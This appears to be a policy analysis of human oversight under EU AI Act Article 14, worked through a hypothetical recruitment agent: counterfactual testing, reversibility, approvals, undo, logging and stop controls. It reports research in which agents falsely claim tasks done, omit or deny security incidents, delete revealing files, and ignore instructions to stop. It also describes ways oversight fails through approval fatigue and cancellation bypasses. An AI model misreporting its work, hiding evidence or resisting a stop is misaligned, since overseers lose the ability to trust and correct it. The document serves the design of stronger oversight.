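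Some of these methods could help the software company's engineers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that translates activations into sentences. The tool can reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a model could infer from context. If engineers applied it to the recruitment agent, it might show that the model had inferred Marta's sex from a CV that never states it.

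But the model may register her sex without using it in the score, and current tools can't reliably show whether it did. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent saw a model's transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including the type that translates them into sentences, did not improve the agent's predictions. The translated sentences explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. These tools can suggest what to test, but they can't yet give a recruiter a dependable reason for a score.

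These methods also need access to the weights. Activations exist only on the machine that runs the model, and a hosted interface normally returns only text. Anthropic used its translation tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but a software company that calls the same model over the internet can't do so. Outsiders also can't easily check the newest methods on closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

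With an open-weight model, the company can keep the complete reasoning text, record the activations, and switch neurons off to see whether a score changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models. But the company has to run the model on machines it controls and employ people who understand these tools, which is hard for a small vendor. Open weights also don't make the reasoning text faithful, since every model that Young and Gema and colleagues tested was open-weight.

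### Aids that need no access to the model

The software company can build several aids around a hosted model, the simplest of which is a link from each factual claim in the agent's reasons to the passage in the CV that supports it. The orchestration software can check by ordinary text comparison that the passage exists, which catches invented quotations. A claim that something is missing, such as "No experience with inventory software", has no passage to link to, so the screen should offer a search of the CV instead. Links help the recruiter check whether a claim is true of the CV, but they can't show whether it affected the score.

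Scoring against a fixed rubric goes further by taking part of the decision away from the model. The model answers separate questions about the CV, and ordinary software converts the answers into points. Suppose an employer's rubric gives 30 points for a forklift licence, 4 points for each year of relevant experience up to a maximum of 40, and 30 points for inventory software. An applicant with the licence, eight years of relevant experience and no inventory software gets 30 + 32 + 0 = 62, and the recruiter knows exactly how the software calculated the total.

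The three answers can still be wrong or biased. What the model counts as relevant experience might vary with the applicant's name, so it is safer to ask each question in a separate call, with only the part of the CV needed to answer it. A rubric also gives no credit for strengths that nobody thought to include, which is a drawback in jobs where good candidates come from unusual backgrounds.

A model's stated confidence is worth showing only after testing. If the model writes that it is 90% sure an applicant lacks a qualification, the 90% is generated text like the rest of the answer. The company can test it by taking 200 judgements for which the model stated 90% and counting how many were right. If 150 were right, the screen should show 75% instead (95% interval roughly 69% to 80%). This works for qualifications, where the right answer is known, but hardly at all for a judgement such as "would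 fit the team".

The most informative aid is to rerun a case with one fact changed. Karvonen and colleagues did this with many ordinary prompts, generating 30 responses to each version because a model's answers vary. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

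Now suppose Marta complains, and the agent that rejected her doesn't use a rubric. The agent's stated reason was inventory software, but the recruiter suspects the career break. The software company has built a test mode that disconnects email and the calendar, and the recruiter uses it to run four versions of her CV 30 times each. With invented results, the screen might show this:

| Version of the CV | Passed the cut-off | Change from the original (95% interval) |
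|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 30 (20%) | – |
| Address reformatted, as a control | 7 of 30 (23%) | +3 points (−17 to +24) |
| Inventory software added | 8 of 30 (27%) | +7 points (−15 to +28) |
| Career break closed | 21 of 30 (70%) | +50 points (+28 to +72) |

The interval in the last row comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

$$(0.70-0.20) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{30}+\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{30}} \approx 0.50 \pm 0.22$$

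Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference. Closing the break made this agent much more likely to pass this CV for this job. The recruiter established this by changing the input and observing what happened, and could not have established it from a written reason.

If the recruiter closes the gap in Marta's CV by starting her latest job 14 months earlier, the CV also gains 14 months of experience, and either change could explain the result. Shifting all her earlier jobs 14 months later avoids this, but it makes her career start later, so she may look younger. Any edit to the dates changes something besides the gap. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once before using the results to evaluate their tools.

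The result for inventory software casts doubt on the agent's stated reason but doesn't refute it. The interval still includes increases of up to 28 points. The agent might also penalise both the break and the missing software. If the break alone is enough to make most runs fail, adding the software would barely help while the break remained. Testing a fifth version with both changes would help to settle this. However, the recruiter should avoid trying dozens of edits, because on average one in 20 irrelevant edits will look significant at the 5% level.

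Even a clear result does not prove that the agent treats other applicants with career breaks the same way. Showing that would take paired tests on many CVs. The result also does not prove that Marta's rejection was wrong or show how the model reached its score. Nor does it fully explain the one run that rejected her. Her original CV passed in a fifth of the runs, so chance also played a small part.

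Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, in which an AI agent devises and runs 5 to 15 such experiments, costs roughly $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Rerunning a long agent process could cost more. At $1 to $2 each, investigating 390 rejections a night would cost $390 to $780, so an employer would probably run these tests only for complaints, a weekly sample and applicants close to the cut-off.

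### Does correct interpretation require the cause?

Point (c) leaves open whether the overseer must be able to find out what caused an output. One argument for requiring this is based on the word "correctly". If the recruiter attributes Marta's rejection to missing software experience when her career break caused it, the recruiter has misinterpreted the output. The mistake matters because the true cause may be an unlawful ground for rejection. A score can predict performance well on average and still depend on an applicant's sex. Another argument is that point (c) must require something beyond point (a), which already covers the system's limitations.

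The wording mostly favours a less demanding reading, under which overseers need only reliable cues for using the output correctly. Point (c) refers to the system's output, not to the process behind it, and to the tools that are "available". Article 13 refers to enabling deployers to interpret the output "and use it appropriately". For certain decisions based on high-risk systems, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not of the model's inner workings. As with point (a), the recruiter might only need to know how to use the output, for instance that a score of 62 is too close to a cut-off of 65 to rely on and that the next step is to read the CV.

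This reading is better, because nobody can currently give a full causal account of a large language model's score. Even so, the company should not present untested text on screen as "reasons for this score". Recruiters will take the text to be the cause of the score, which may mislead them more than a bare score would and encourage automation bias. The company should test the stated reasons by changing the relevant facts in the CV, or else label the text as a summary of the CV.

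The word "available" also weakens the provider's position. Changed-fact tests exist, cost little and need no access to the model's weights, so a provider would struggle to argue that no available method gives evidence of what caused an output. When an applicant such as Marta complains, the recruiter should at least be able to run such a test.

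## Overriding and reversing the actions of an agent

Suppose the recruiter concludes from the changed-fact test that Marta was denied an interview because of her career break. If the agent had only ranked applicants, the recruiter could move her above the cut-off, and she would never hear about the score of 62. But the agent emailed her a rejection at three in the morning. Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. That wording is harder to apply to an email that has already arrived than to a recommendation awaiting a person's decision.

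### Four powers over an output

The Act doesn't define these powers. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 may eventually explain them, since DIN's table of contents lists separate requirements for functions that disregard, override and reverse. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Until there is a final text, the ordinary meaning of the words gives a workable scheme:

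| Power | When the output is a recommendation | When the output is an action |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | The recruiter reads the CV without asking for a score | The recruiter takes the application out of the agent's queue before the run |
| Disregarding | The recruiter sees the score and ignores it | Works only while the action is on hold |
| Overriding | The recruiter replaces "reject" with "interview" | The recruiter blocks or changes the tool call; after execution, this takes a new action |
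| Reversing | The recruiter restores a status that somebody changed because of the score | The recruiter restores the earlier state, if that is still possible |

The power not to use the system is easy to overlook. An agent that monitors an inbox may start processing an application seconds after it arrives, so the recruiter needs a way to exclude a job or an applicant in advance. An override also has to remain in force when the agent runs again. If the agent rescores everyone the next night, it could put Marta back at 62 and undo the recruiter's decision, so the orchestration software should prevent later runs from changing a person's decision.

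Point (d) is best read as requiring that, for every action that could seriously harm someone, at least one of the powers it lists works in time. Article 3 counts decisions that can influence an environment among a system's outputs, and a rejection email communicates a decision, so a software company would have a weak argument that the "output" is only the score and that correcting it in the database is enough. Requiring every action to be reversible would go too far, because no provider can make a delivered email reversible and the abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". But the provider can hold the email before it is sent so that a person can override it.

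### Which actions can be undone

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, traces recent recovery methods for agents to the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long process into steps and gives each one a compensating step, which the software runs if a later step fails.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to agents. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Others have an exact inverse. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a ticket for a fee. For an irreversible action, compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model cannot lower these costs once the agent has acted. Lowering them requires different tools or a different order of work. The recruitment agent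 should therefore finish scoring all the candidates before it sends any emails.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A saved score normally meets all three conditions. An email to an applicant does not meet the third, even with a full backup, because the applicant has received it.

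Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi treat content delivered to outsiders as irreversible because nothing can make the recipient forget it. If Marta receives a correction within an hour, she may suffer only an unpleasant morning. If it arrives three weeks later, after someone else has signed the contract, it is too late to help her. It is safer to assume that corrections will arrive late and design the system to treat a rejection as final.

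| Action of the recruitment agent | Class | What the recruiter can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read an application or search the hiring criteria | Changes nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Save a score or a ranking | Can be undone | Restore the old value, if the software kept it |
| Save a note to memory | Can be undone | Delete the note and rescore every applicant it affected |
| Reserve a slot in the interviewer's calendar | Can be undone until an invitation goes out | Release the slot |
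| Invite an applicant to an interview | Can only be compensated | Honour the invitation, or cancel and apologise |
| Send a rejection | Final | Reopen the file and send a correction, which may come too late |

Other people might classify some of these actions differently. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the draft labels, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The software company should therefore write down why it classified each action as it did, especially if it relies on labels that came with a third-party calendar or email tool.

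Most agents rarely take irreversible actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by software belonging to Anthropic's business customers and judged 0.8% of actions irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If a recruitment agent takes 12 actions per application and the last is an irreversible rejection, about 8% of its actions are irreversible, roughly ten times the share in that study.

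### When later review is not enough

Nannini and colleagues distinguish review after the fact, intervention while an action is under way, and continuous monitoring. An employer that lets the agent finish its run and has a recruiter check the results the next day is relying on the first. Nannini and colleagues consider later review alone "structurally insufficient" if the provider's risk assessment finds that an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs real-time measures, such as confirmation before high-impact actions, undo functions where feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

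When an agent's action cannot be reversed, a later review may come too late to reduce the harm to the person affected. The provider is not allowed to sell a system with an unacceptable remaining risk, so it has to have a human decide before the agent takes such an action.

Outside biometric identification, Nannini and colleagues see no requirement for prior approval of an agent's actions if the remaining risk is acceptable without it. The draft standard also seems to allow actions without prior approval, because its contents include retrospective review as a category of oversight measure, alongside continuous monitoring and alert-triggered intervention.

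For the recruitment agent, the dispute is therefore about how bad a wrong rejection is. The employer could say that recruiters make mistakes too, that vacancies stay open for weeks, and that anyone wrongly rejected can still get an interview. This is a fair point about a single error that someone finds the next morning, but someone has to find it. Suppose 20 of 390 rejections are wrong and the recruiter reviews a random tenth of the 390. On average, even a perfect reviewer would find only two of the wrong rejections and leave about 18 in place, and more than one time in ten the sample would contain none. Sampling is a good way to discover that the agent misreads a criterion, but it protects few of the applicants already wrongly rejected. The argument of Nannini and colleagues therefore holds for rejections that nobody has checked.

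### Approving chosen actions

The most direct solution is for the orchestration software to hold a tool call, such as one that sends a rejection, until the recruiter approves it. An instruction in the prompt to "always ask first" is not enough, because the model may not follow it. The recruiter should see the email as it will be sent, the recipient's address, the reason for the rejection and the relevant part of the CV. If the agent changes the text after approval, the approval should lapse.

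The cost depends on how many actions need a click. For $N$ applications with $a$ approvals each and $t$ seconds per approval, the hours of work are:

$$H = \frac{N \times a \times t}{3600}$$

If an agent proposes to reject 500 job applications and takes 12 actions on each, including the rejection itself, approving every action at 30 seconds each takes $500 \times 12 \times 30 / 3600 = 50$ hours. Approving only the rejections takes about 4.2 hours. The other 5,500 approvals would mostly cover actions such as opening a file, adding about 46 hours of paid work while protecting almost nobody.

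Reviewing the 500 rejections at 30 seconds each allows only a glance at each CV. At three minutes each, the review takes 25 hours. A compromise is to spend three minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful cases, such as scanned CVs and scores near the cut-off, and 30 seconds on each of the other 400. This takes about 8.3 hours, or one long working day.

Bristows recommends a similar tiered approach, in which routine actions run automatically and are logged, more significant ones go to a named approver, and the software blocks the most serious or irreversible ones or requires sign-off for them. The firm warns that busy teams will approve actions without proper review if they have to approve every step.

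Sorting actions by reversibility does not necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded agent runs. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their own rule would have required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any action that writes data. Their rule did better on security. It would have held all 29 harmful actions that they could attribute to an attack, while the simple rule would have held 18. The difference came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. Nobody approved or refused anything in this replay, so it doesn't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

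Their rule restricts outgoing messages more tightly once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. This is sensible for an agent that reads strangers' CVs, any of which may contain hidden instructions. The software company could let the agent write only to the address in the application and hold any other message, whatever its content.

### What people do with approvals

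Most of the field data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or chosen not to see them again for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

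In a controlled experiment on careless approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The tired human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (90%).

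In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier works better than constant prompting. He also notes that the classifier still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through malicious instructions. Anthropic was arguing for its own product's new default, and the commands concerned code.

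The figures are still a serious warning for recruitment. If 25 of 500 rejections were wrong and recruiters caught only 13.6% of them, about 22 wrong rejections would reach applicants. The software company should therefore run the planted-error test on its approval screen before relying on the screen. It could also use a second model to flag doubtful rejections for closer review. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so the second model can direct the recruiter's attention but can't replace the recruiter.

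Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for fairly new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

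The interpretation is plausible, although the study can't fully separate experience from other differences, such as more ambitious tasks. Its data comes from one model provider and mostly covers software engineering. In the customers' data, human involvement also fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works for a programmer who sits in front of the screen and can restore yesterday's code. It works much less well for the recruitment agent, because nobody is watching overnight and stopping the agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent. The software company should therefore not offer recruiters a "don't ask again" option for rejections. Nannini and colleagues want deployers to be able to adjust the limits of automation, which is reasonable as long as the provider sets a minimum level of oversight that the employer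 can't switch off.

### Approving a plan

The recruiter can approve a plan before the run starts instead of approving individual actions. The plan might be to score 500 applications against four criteria, invite the top ten and reject everyone below 65. Reviewing the plan takes minutes, and people seem to read plans more critically than individual requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have just wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detected errors.

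The weakness is that the recruiter approves a rule without knowing whom it will affect. "Reject everyone below 65" may look reasonable to a recruiter who doesn't foresee that the agent will give Marta a 62 because of a career break. The agent may also depart from the plan, or follow it while misreading a criterion. The orchestration software can enforce parts of the plan, for example by refusing an eleventh invitation or pausing if the agent tries to reject more than 450 people, but it can't check whether the agent applied "relevant experience" as the recruiter meant it.

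Plan approval therefore can't satisfy point (d) by itself, because it doesn't let the recruiter decide about a particular applicant. It works better as the first stage of a longer process. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight that only reacts to an agent has structural limits. It proposes a repeated cycle of specifying the work in advance, overseeing the run and inspecting the results, and suggests that this cycle could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26.

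### Delaying the effect

The software can delay each rejection by holding it in a queue until a set time, so the recruiter can cancel it before it becomes final. The agent can keep working in the meantime, and an applicant loses very little by waiting a day longer for a rejection.

But the delay has to be longer than the review. Say the run ends at six, the recruiter starts at nine, and the emails go out at noon. At 30 seconds each, the recruiter can check 360 of the 500 rejections by noon, and the other 140 go out unread. The draft standard's contents include a heading on the reaction timeframe, so the final text may require providers to calculate whether the delay leaves enough time for review.

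A delay also means that emails go out unless someone stops them, so if the recruiter is ill, every email is still sent on schedule. The software company can avoid this by sending only the rejections that somebody has opened, but the delay then becomes a form of approval again, with the same drawbacks. Long delays are less suitable for interview invitations because someone may book another meeting in the same slot.

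### Undoing what the agent did

An undo function lets the recruiter reverse the agent's actions. It takes no effort until someone needs it, and it works well for scores, rankings and notes. The usual method is to save a copy of the earlier state and restore it on request, but restoring it can destroy work other people have done since.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and a second writer had then changed elsewhere. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work in all four test files. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, unless both changes affected the same line, in which case it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the recruiter's case, the agent might lower Marta's score at three and a colleague might add a note about a phone call at ten. An undo at eleven should restore the score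 and keep the note.

If the agent has misread a criterion, the recruiter has to reverse many actions at once. Zhai and colleagues propose rolling back to just before the earliest conflicting action that cannot be exactly undone, compensating for what followed where possible, and continuing from there. In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, this matched the quality of restarting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, if the recruitment agent saved its misreading to memory before it sent the first wrong email, the rollback would start at the email and leave the faulty note in place, so the software also has to trace the error back to the note.

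The undo screen should also show what it cannot reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback window that previews which steps the software would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for. For the recruiter, it might read: "388 scores will be restored. 2 scores will be left as they are because a colleague has since changed them. 390 rejection emails cannot be recalled." A single button labelled "Undo run" would wrongly suggest that the emails could be undone too.

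### Pausing only the steps that depend on a held action

Approvals slow an agent down most when one held action stops everything else. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software track which planned actions depend on which others. It would then suspend only the actions that need the result of the held one, and check them against current data before releasing them. They argue that this removes a bottleneck that would otherwise tempt organisations to reduce oversight. While Marta's rejection waits for the recruiter's decision, the agent can keep reading the other applications.

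The difficulty is that applicants compete with each other. If the employer has ten interview slots and the recruiter might move Marta into the top ten, the tenth invitation depends on the decision about her, even though no data passes directly from her file to the other applicant's. The agent's memory creates similar links, since a doubtful note may affect every later score. If the software doesn't know about these connections, it will invite the tenth applicant while the recruiter is still deciding, and the employer will then have to add an interview or cancel one. For recruitment, it is simplest to let all reading and scoring continue but hold every email about a job until the recruiter has settled the open cases for it. (Halting the whole agent raises separate problems.)

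### Why the agent's own report is not enough

All these designs depend on the recruiter knowing what the agent has done. The recruiter can learn this most easily from the agent's own summary, but that summary is generated text and can be wrong.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave language-model agents email accounts, persistent memory, file systems and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted them, for example claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so to remove a secret it disabled its whole email client, without reliably checking whether the secret was gone. The study set out to find failures, so it shows that false completion reports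 happen but not how often.

Such reports need not involve deception. In one test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process kept restoring a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write happened to succeed in the short gap before the fault returned. Checks of the actual outcome caught all 11 false reports. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The recruitment agent could make the same mistake if the calendar accepts a booking and then drops it when synchronising with another calendar.

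Agents' reports also leave things out. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined coding agents that ran planted code because it had taken the name of a software module they needed. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed awareness of a risk in 46 of these but mentioned the security issue in only 13 of the final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, but independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. In some trials the agent also deleted or overwrote the file that would have revealed this. The overseer therefore needs a history of the agent's actions, because neither the report nor the final state is enough.

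*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measured how much information is missing from coding agents' reports in general. The same observer answered identical questions about 37 tasks, once with only the agent's reports and once with the full record of its work. The share of information the observer could recover was 40.7 percentage points lower with the reports alone.

The orchestration software is the natural place to keep the log, because every tool call passes through it and the model can't edit the log, provided the agent has no tool that reaches it. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, recommends recording both what the agent requested and what happened, together with the model and policy version active at the time. For example, the agent might report in its morning summary that it sent 390 rejections, when the log shows 390 requests, six of which the mail server refused. The recruiter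 would not learn from the summary that those six applicants are still waiting for an answer.

Commentators disagree about how much to record. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a Commission discussion forum that also promotes an open-source tool, argues that every consequential action needs its own logged decision (permitted, sent to a person, or denied) with a reason. Remy Wehrung replied that constant checks could turn into a system of advance clearance for everything, and that companies should first justify an agent's permissions. Both seem right about the recruitment agent. Logging every action takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to approve it, but it doesn't justify giving the agent unrestricted use of an email account.

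The record should cover the people as well. Nannini and colleagues want it to include the proposed action, the risk assessment, the notice to the overseer, the person's decision, the reasons for it and the result. Without this, they argue, a provider can show that it designed oversight but not that anyone exercised it. But if the log shows that a recruiter approved 500 rejections in 12 minutes, about 1.4 seconds per applicant, the employer will find it hard to claim that anyone reviewed them.

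## Stopping an agent in a safe state

Suppose the recruiter who approved 500 rejections in 12 minutes then notices that the agent counted applicants with foreign degrees as having no degree. The agent has already sent 200 of the emails and is sending 20 more each minute. Blocking the other 300 one at a time would take too long, so the recruiter has to stop the agent.

Article 14(4)(e), in the European Commission's edition, lets overseers intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". An intervention can be narrow, such as suspending all emails about one job while the agent continues with the rest. An interruption halts the whole system. The word "or" might let a provider offer only one of these options, but a recruitment agent should have both. Suspending one job at a time can't contain a fault that affects all of them, and a recruiter whose only option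 is to halt everything may hesitate over a small problem.

The button has to halt the whole *system*, so switching off the model isn't enough.

### What exactly stops

The orchestration software can easily stop the model from generating text by closing the connection. But if the model has already returned tool calls for a dozen rejections, the software can still carry them out.

Blocking further tool calls prevents new actions but doesn't cancel those that other software has already accepted. The email service may still send messages scheduled for noon, and a second agent that the first one started may still be working through its share of the applications.

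The Act does not define a safe state. A workable definition is that the stopped system causes no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. Suppose an agent marked 500 applicants as rejected in an employer's database and then began emailing them. If the model stops producing output after 200 emails, the other 300 people are rejected on file without knowing it. Nobody will open their applications again, and the database may have its own rule that sends a standard rejection to everyone with that status.

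### Why the stop belongs outside the model

The software company can't rely on the agent to stop itself. Munirathinam found in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) that language models do not always comply with instructions to stop. Software that cut off the agent's loop stopped it in all 120 trials of that method, because a model that gets no further turn can't continue.

Ordinary software can also fail to stop an agent. Many companies build their orchestration software on an open-source agent framework, which comes with functions for cancelling a run or holding an action for approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six of these frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all six, under at least one common set-up, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Often the tool was running in a separate thread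 that the cancellation didn't reach.

Five of the six frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, another action planned for the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. In LangGraph, resuming a paused run could also repeat an action from before the pause, so an applicant might receive the same rejection twice.

These tests show what the frameworks allow, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. Khan found that on more realistic tasks, models usually made one change at a time, which avoids the approval problem. But a recruiter who presses stop will assume that the agent can do nothing more, and the company should make sure that it can't.

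Khan proposes a gate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Once someone cancels a run, the gate blocks all further actions from that run. In the tests, it blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each change, but it only works if no action can bypass it. A company will struggle to ensure this if it lets the model provider run some tools on the provider's servers. The company should at least keep the email tool behind its own gate.

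### The stop in order

When the recruiter presses stop, the mail server has delivered 200 rejections. Another 12 are in the mail queue, one is on its way to the server with no confirmation yet, and the agent hasn't started on the remaining 287. The agent has also reserved an interview slot for another applicant but not sent the invitation.

The software first blocks new tool calls, because this takes a single switch and doesn't depend on the model. The system in *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar order when an agent's instructions change partway through a task. It withdraws the old run's permission to publish output before winding down the remaining work. The block must also cover whatever starts the agent. If each incoming application starts a new run, the next one could restart the recruitment agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which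 documents the safety features of agents on the market, notes that stop controls are relevant for agents that run continuously or start on a trigger.

Next, the software withdraws the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens it uses to reach other systems. Nannini and colleagues list the usual systems for a recruitment agent as the applicant tracking system, the calendar, email and the internal HR database. This blocks calls that bypass the gate. But some access tokens keep working until they expire, so the company should issue short-lived ones. The clean-up needs access to the same systems, so it should have its own account, which can cancel emails and release calendar slots but can't send anything.

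The software then cancels the queued jobs and any helper agents that the main agent started for part of the work. Pausing them is risky. OpenAI traced an outage of about 30 minutes to automated changes that queued up while a safety mechanism paused the system that carried them out. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and put several model servers out of service. If the recruitment software only pauses its mail queue, the 12 rejections will go out as soon as somebody restarts it.

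After that, the software finishes or rolls back whatever is half done. It can release the reserved interview slot, since nobody outside the company knows about it. The unconfirmed email is harder to handle. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action did not happen, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. The software should therefore check the mail server's log and, if the log doesn't show whether the email was sent, list it as unknown. The same work warns that a compensating action can itself fail, for example when a correction goes to a full mailbox.

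A rollback must also cover the agent's memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deleting the last few turns from the prompt doesn't undo a saved file or a request already sent. The software must also remove the abandoned turns from the session history and reverse unfinished changes to memory, or the agent may load them again after a restart. The model's server can also retain computation from an abandoned branch. In an audit that the paper cites, this leftover computation changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the prompt no longer contained the discarded text. A software company that uses a hosted model can't inspect that server, so it should ask the model provider how abandoned sessions are cleared.

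A rollback can destroy evidence, so the software should copy the agent's memory, queue and database entries before it changes any of them. Like the agent, the clean-up account must not be able to alter the log.

Finally, the software hands the case to a named person. A message that the run has stopped is of little use without a list like this one:

| State of the rejection | Number | What the recruiter has to do |
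|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 200 | Recheck the affected applicants and correct wrong rejections |
| Cancelled in the mail queue | 12 | Review again; the software has reset the status to "under review" |
| Delivery unknown | 1 | Ask the mail administrator, and send nothing until the answer is clear |
| Not started | 287 | Review again; the software has reset the status to "under review" |

### Safe states where no machine moves

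A saw is usually safe when the blade has stopped and the power is off. A recruitment agent has no blade, and it can do harm while it is completely idle, because people are waiting for its answers and other software acts on its records. A reasonable test for such a system has four conditions:

- No action of the stopped run can still take effect.
- Every action it began is finished, reversed or on a list for a person to resolve.
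- Everyone whose case is open has a person responsible for it and a date by which that person will act.
- Restarting the system will not repeat or release anything from the stopped run.

It is less clear whether the state can be safe while 200 people have rejections that may be wrong. The stop should also keep the vacancy open until someone has rechecked the 200, so that the harm does not grow. If the employer fills the vacancy first, a rejection that the recruiter could have corrected becomes final. The stop should not have to repair all earlier harm, because no button can do that and point (d) already covers reversing outputs.

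The agent may have been right about most of the 200 applicants it rejected, so immediately emailing all of them to ignore the rejection would be a mistake. If 30 of them have foreign degrees, the recruiter can reread those applications in an hour and a half, at three minutes each, and write only to the people whose result changes. Correcting the error only for the 300 who haven't heard yet would be worse, because two applicants with the same degree would be treated differently just because one came earlier in the sending order.

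### When stopping does harm

Halting a recruitment agent does little harm, because applicants can wait another day. Annex III also covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or triage emergency patients, where a sudden halt may do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

A benefits agency might use an agent to calculate and release 1,000 monthly payments. After 600 payments, a caseworker notices that about 2% of the amounts are wrong. Releasing the other 400 would probably add about eight wrong payments, while stopping everything would leave 400 people without money when the rent is due. The better safe state is to pay each remaining person last month's amount, block all new refusals and reductions, and have staff correct the differences later. A different safe state is needed if payments are going to a criminal's bank account. The agency therefore needs separate stops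 for payments, reductions and changes of bank details.

In an emergency department, a triage system orders waiting patients by urgency. If it halts and the screen goes blank, staff may lose track of someone who is getting worse. A safer stop keeps the last order on the screen, clearly shows the time of the last update, and sends every new arrival to a nurse for assessment. That order becomes less reliable with each minute, so nurses also have to reassess the patients already on it. This only works if enough nurses are on shift, which the hospital has to arrange in advance.

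For each type of action, the system provider should specify what happens if no person makes a decision. For example, the system should hold a rejection that has not yet been sent, but regular payments should normally continue. The instructions for use should explain these defaults, because the employer, agency or hospital using the system has to provide the staff to handle them.

### Stops that nobody ordered

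The model can also become unavailable without anyone pressing a stop button. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's API was degraded or unavailable from 3:16 pm to 7:38 pm Pacific time. That was 00:16 to 04:38 the next morning in Brussels, when a recruitment agent might well be partway through its nightly run.

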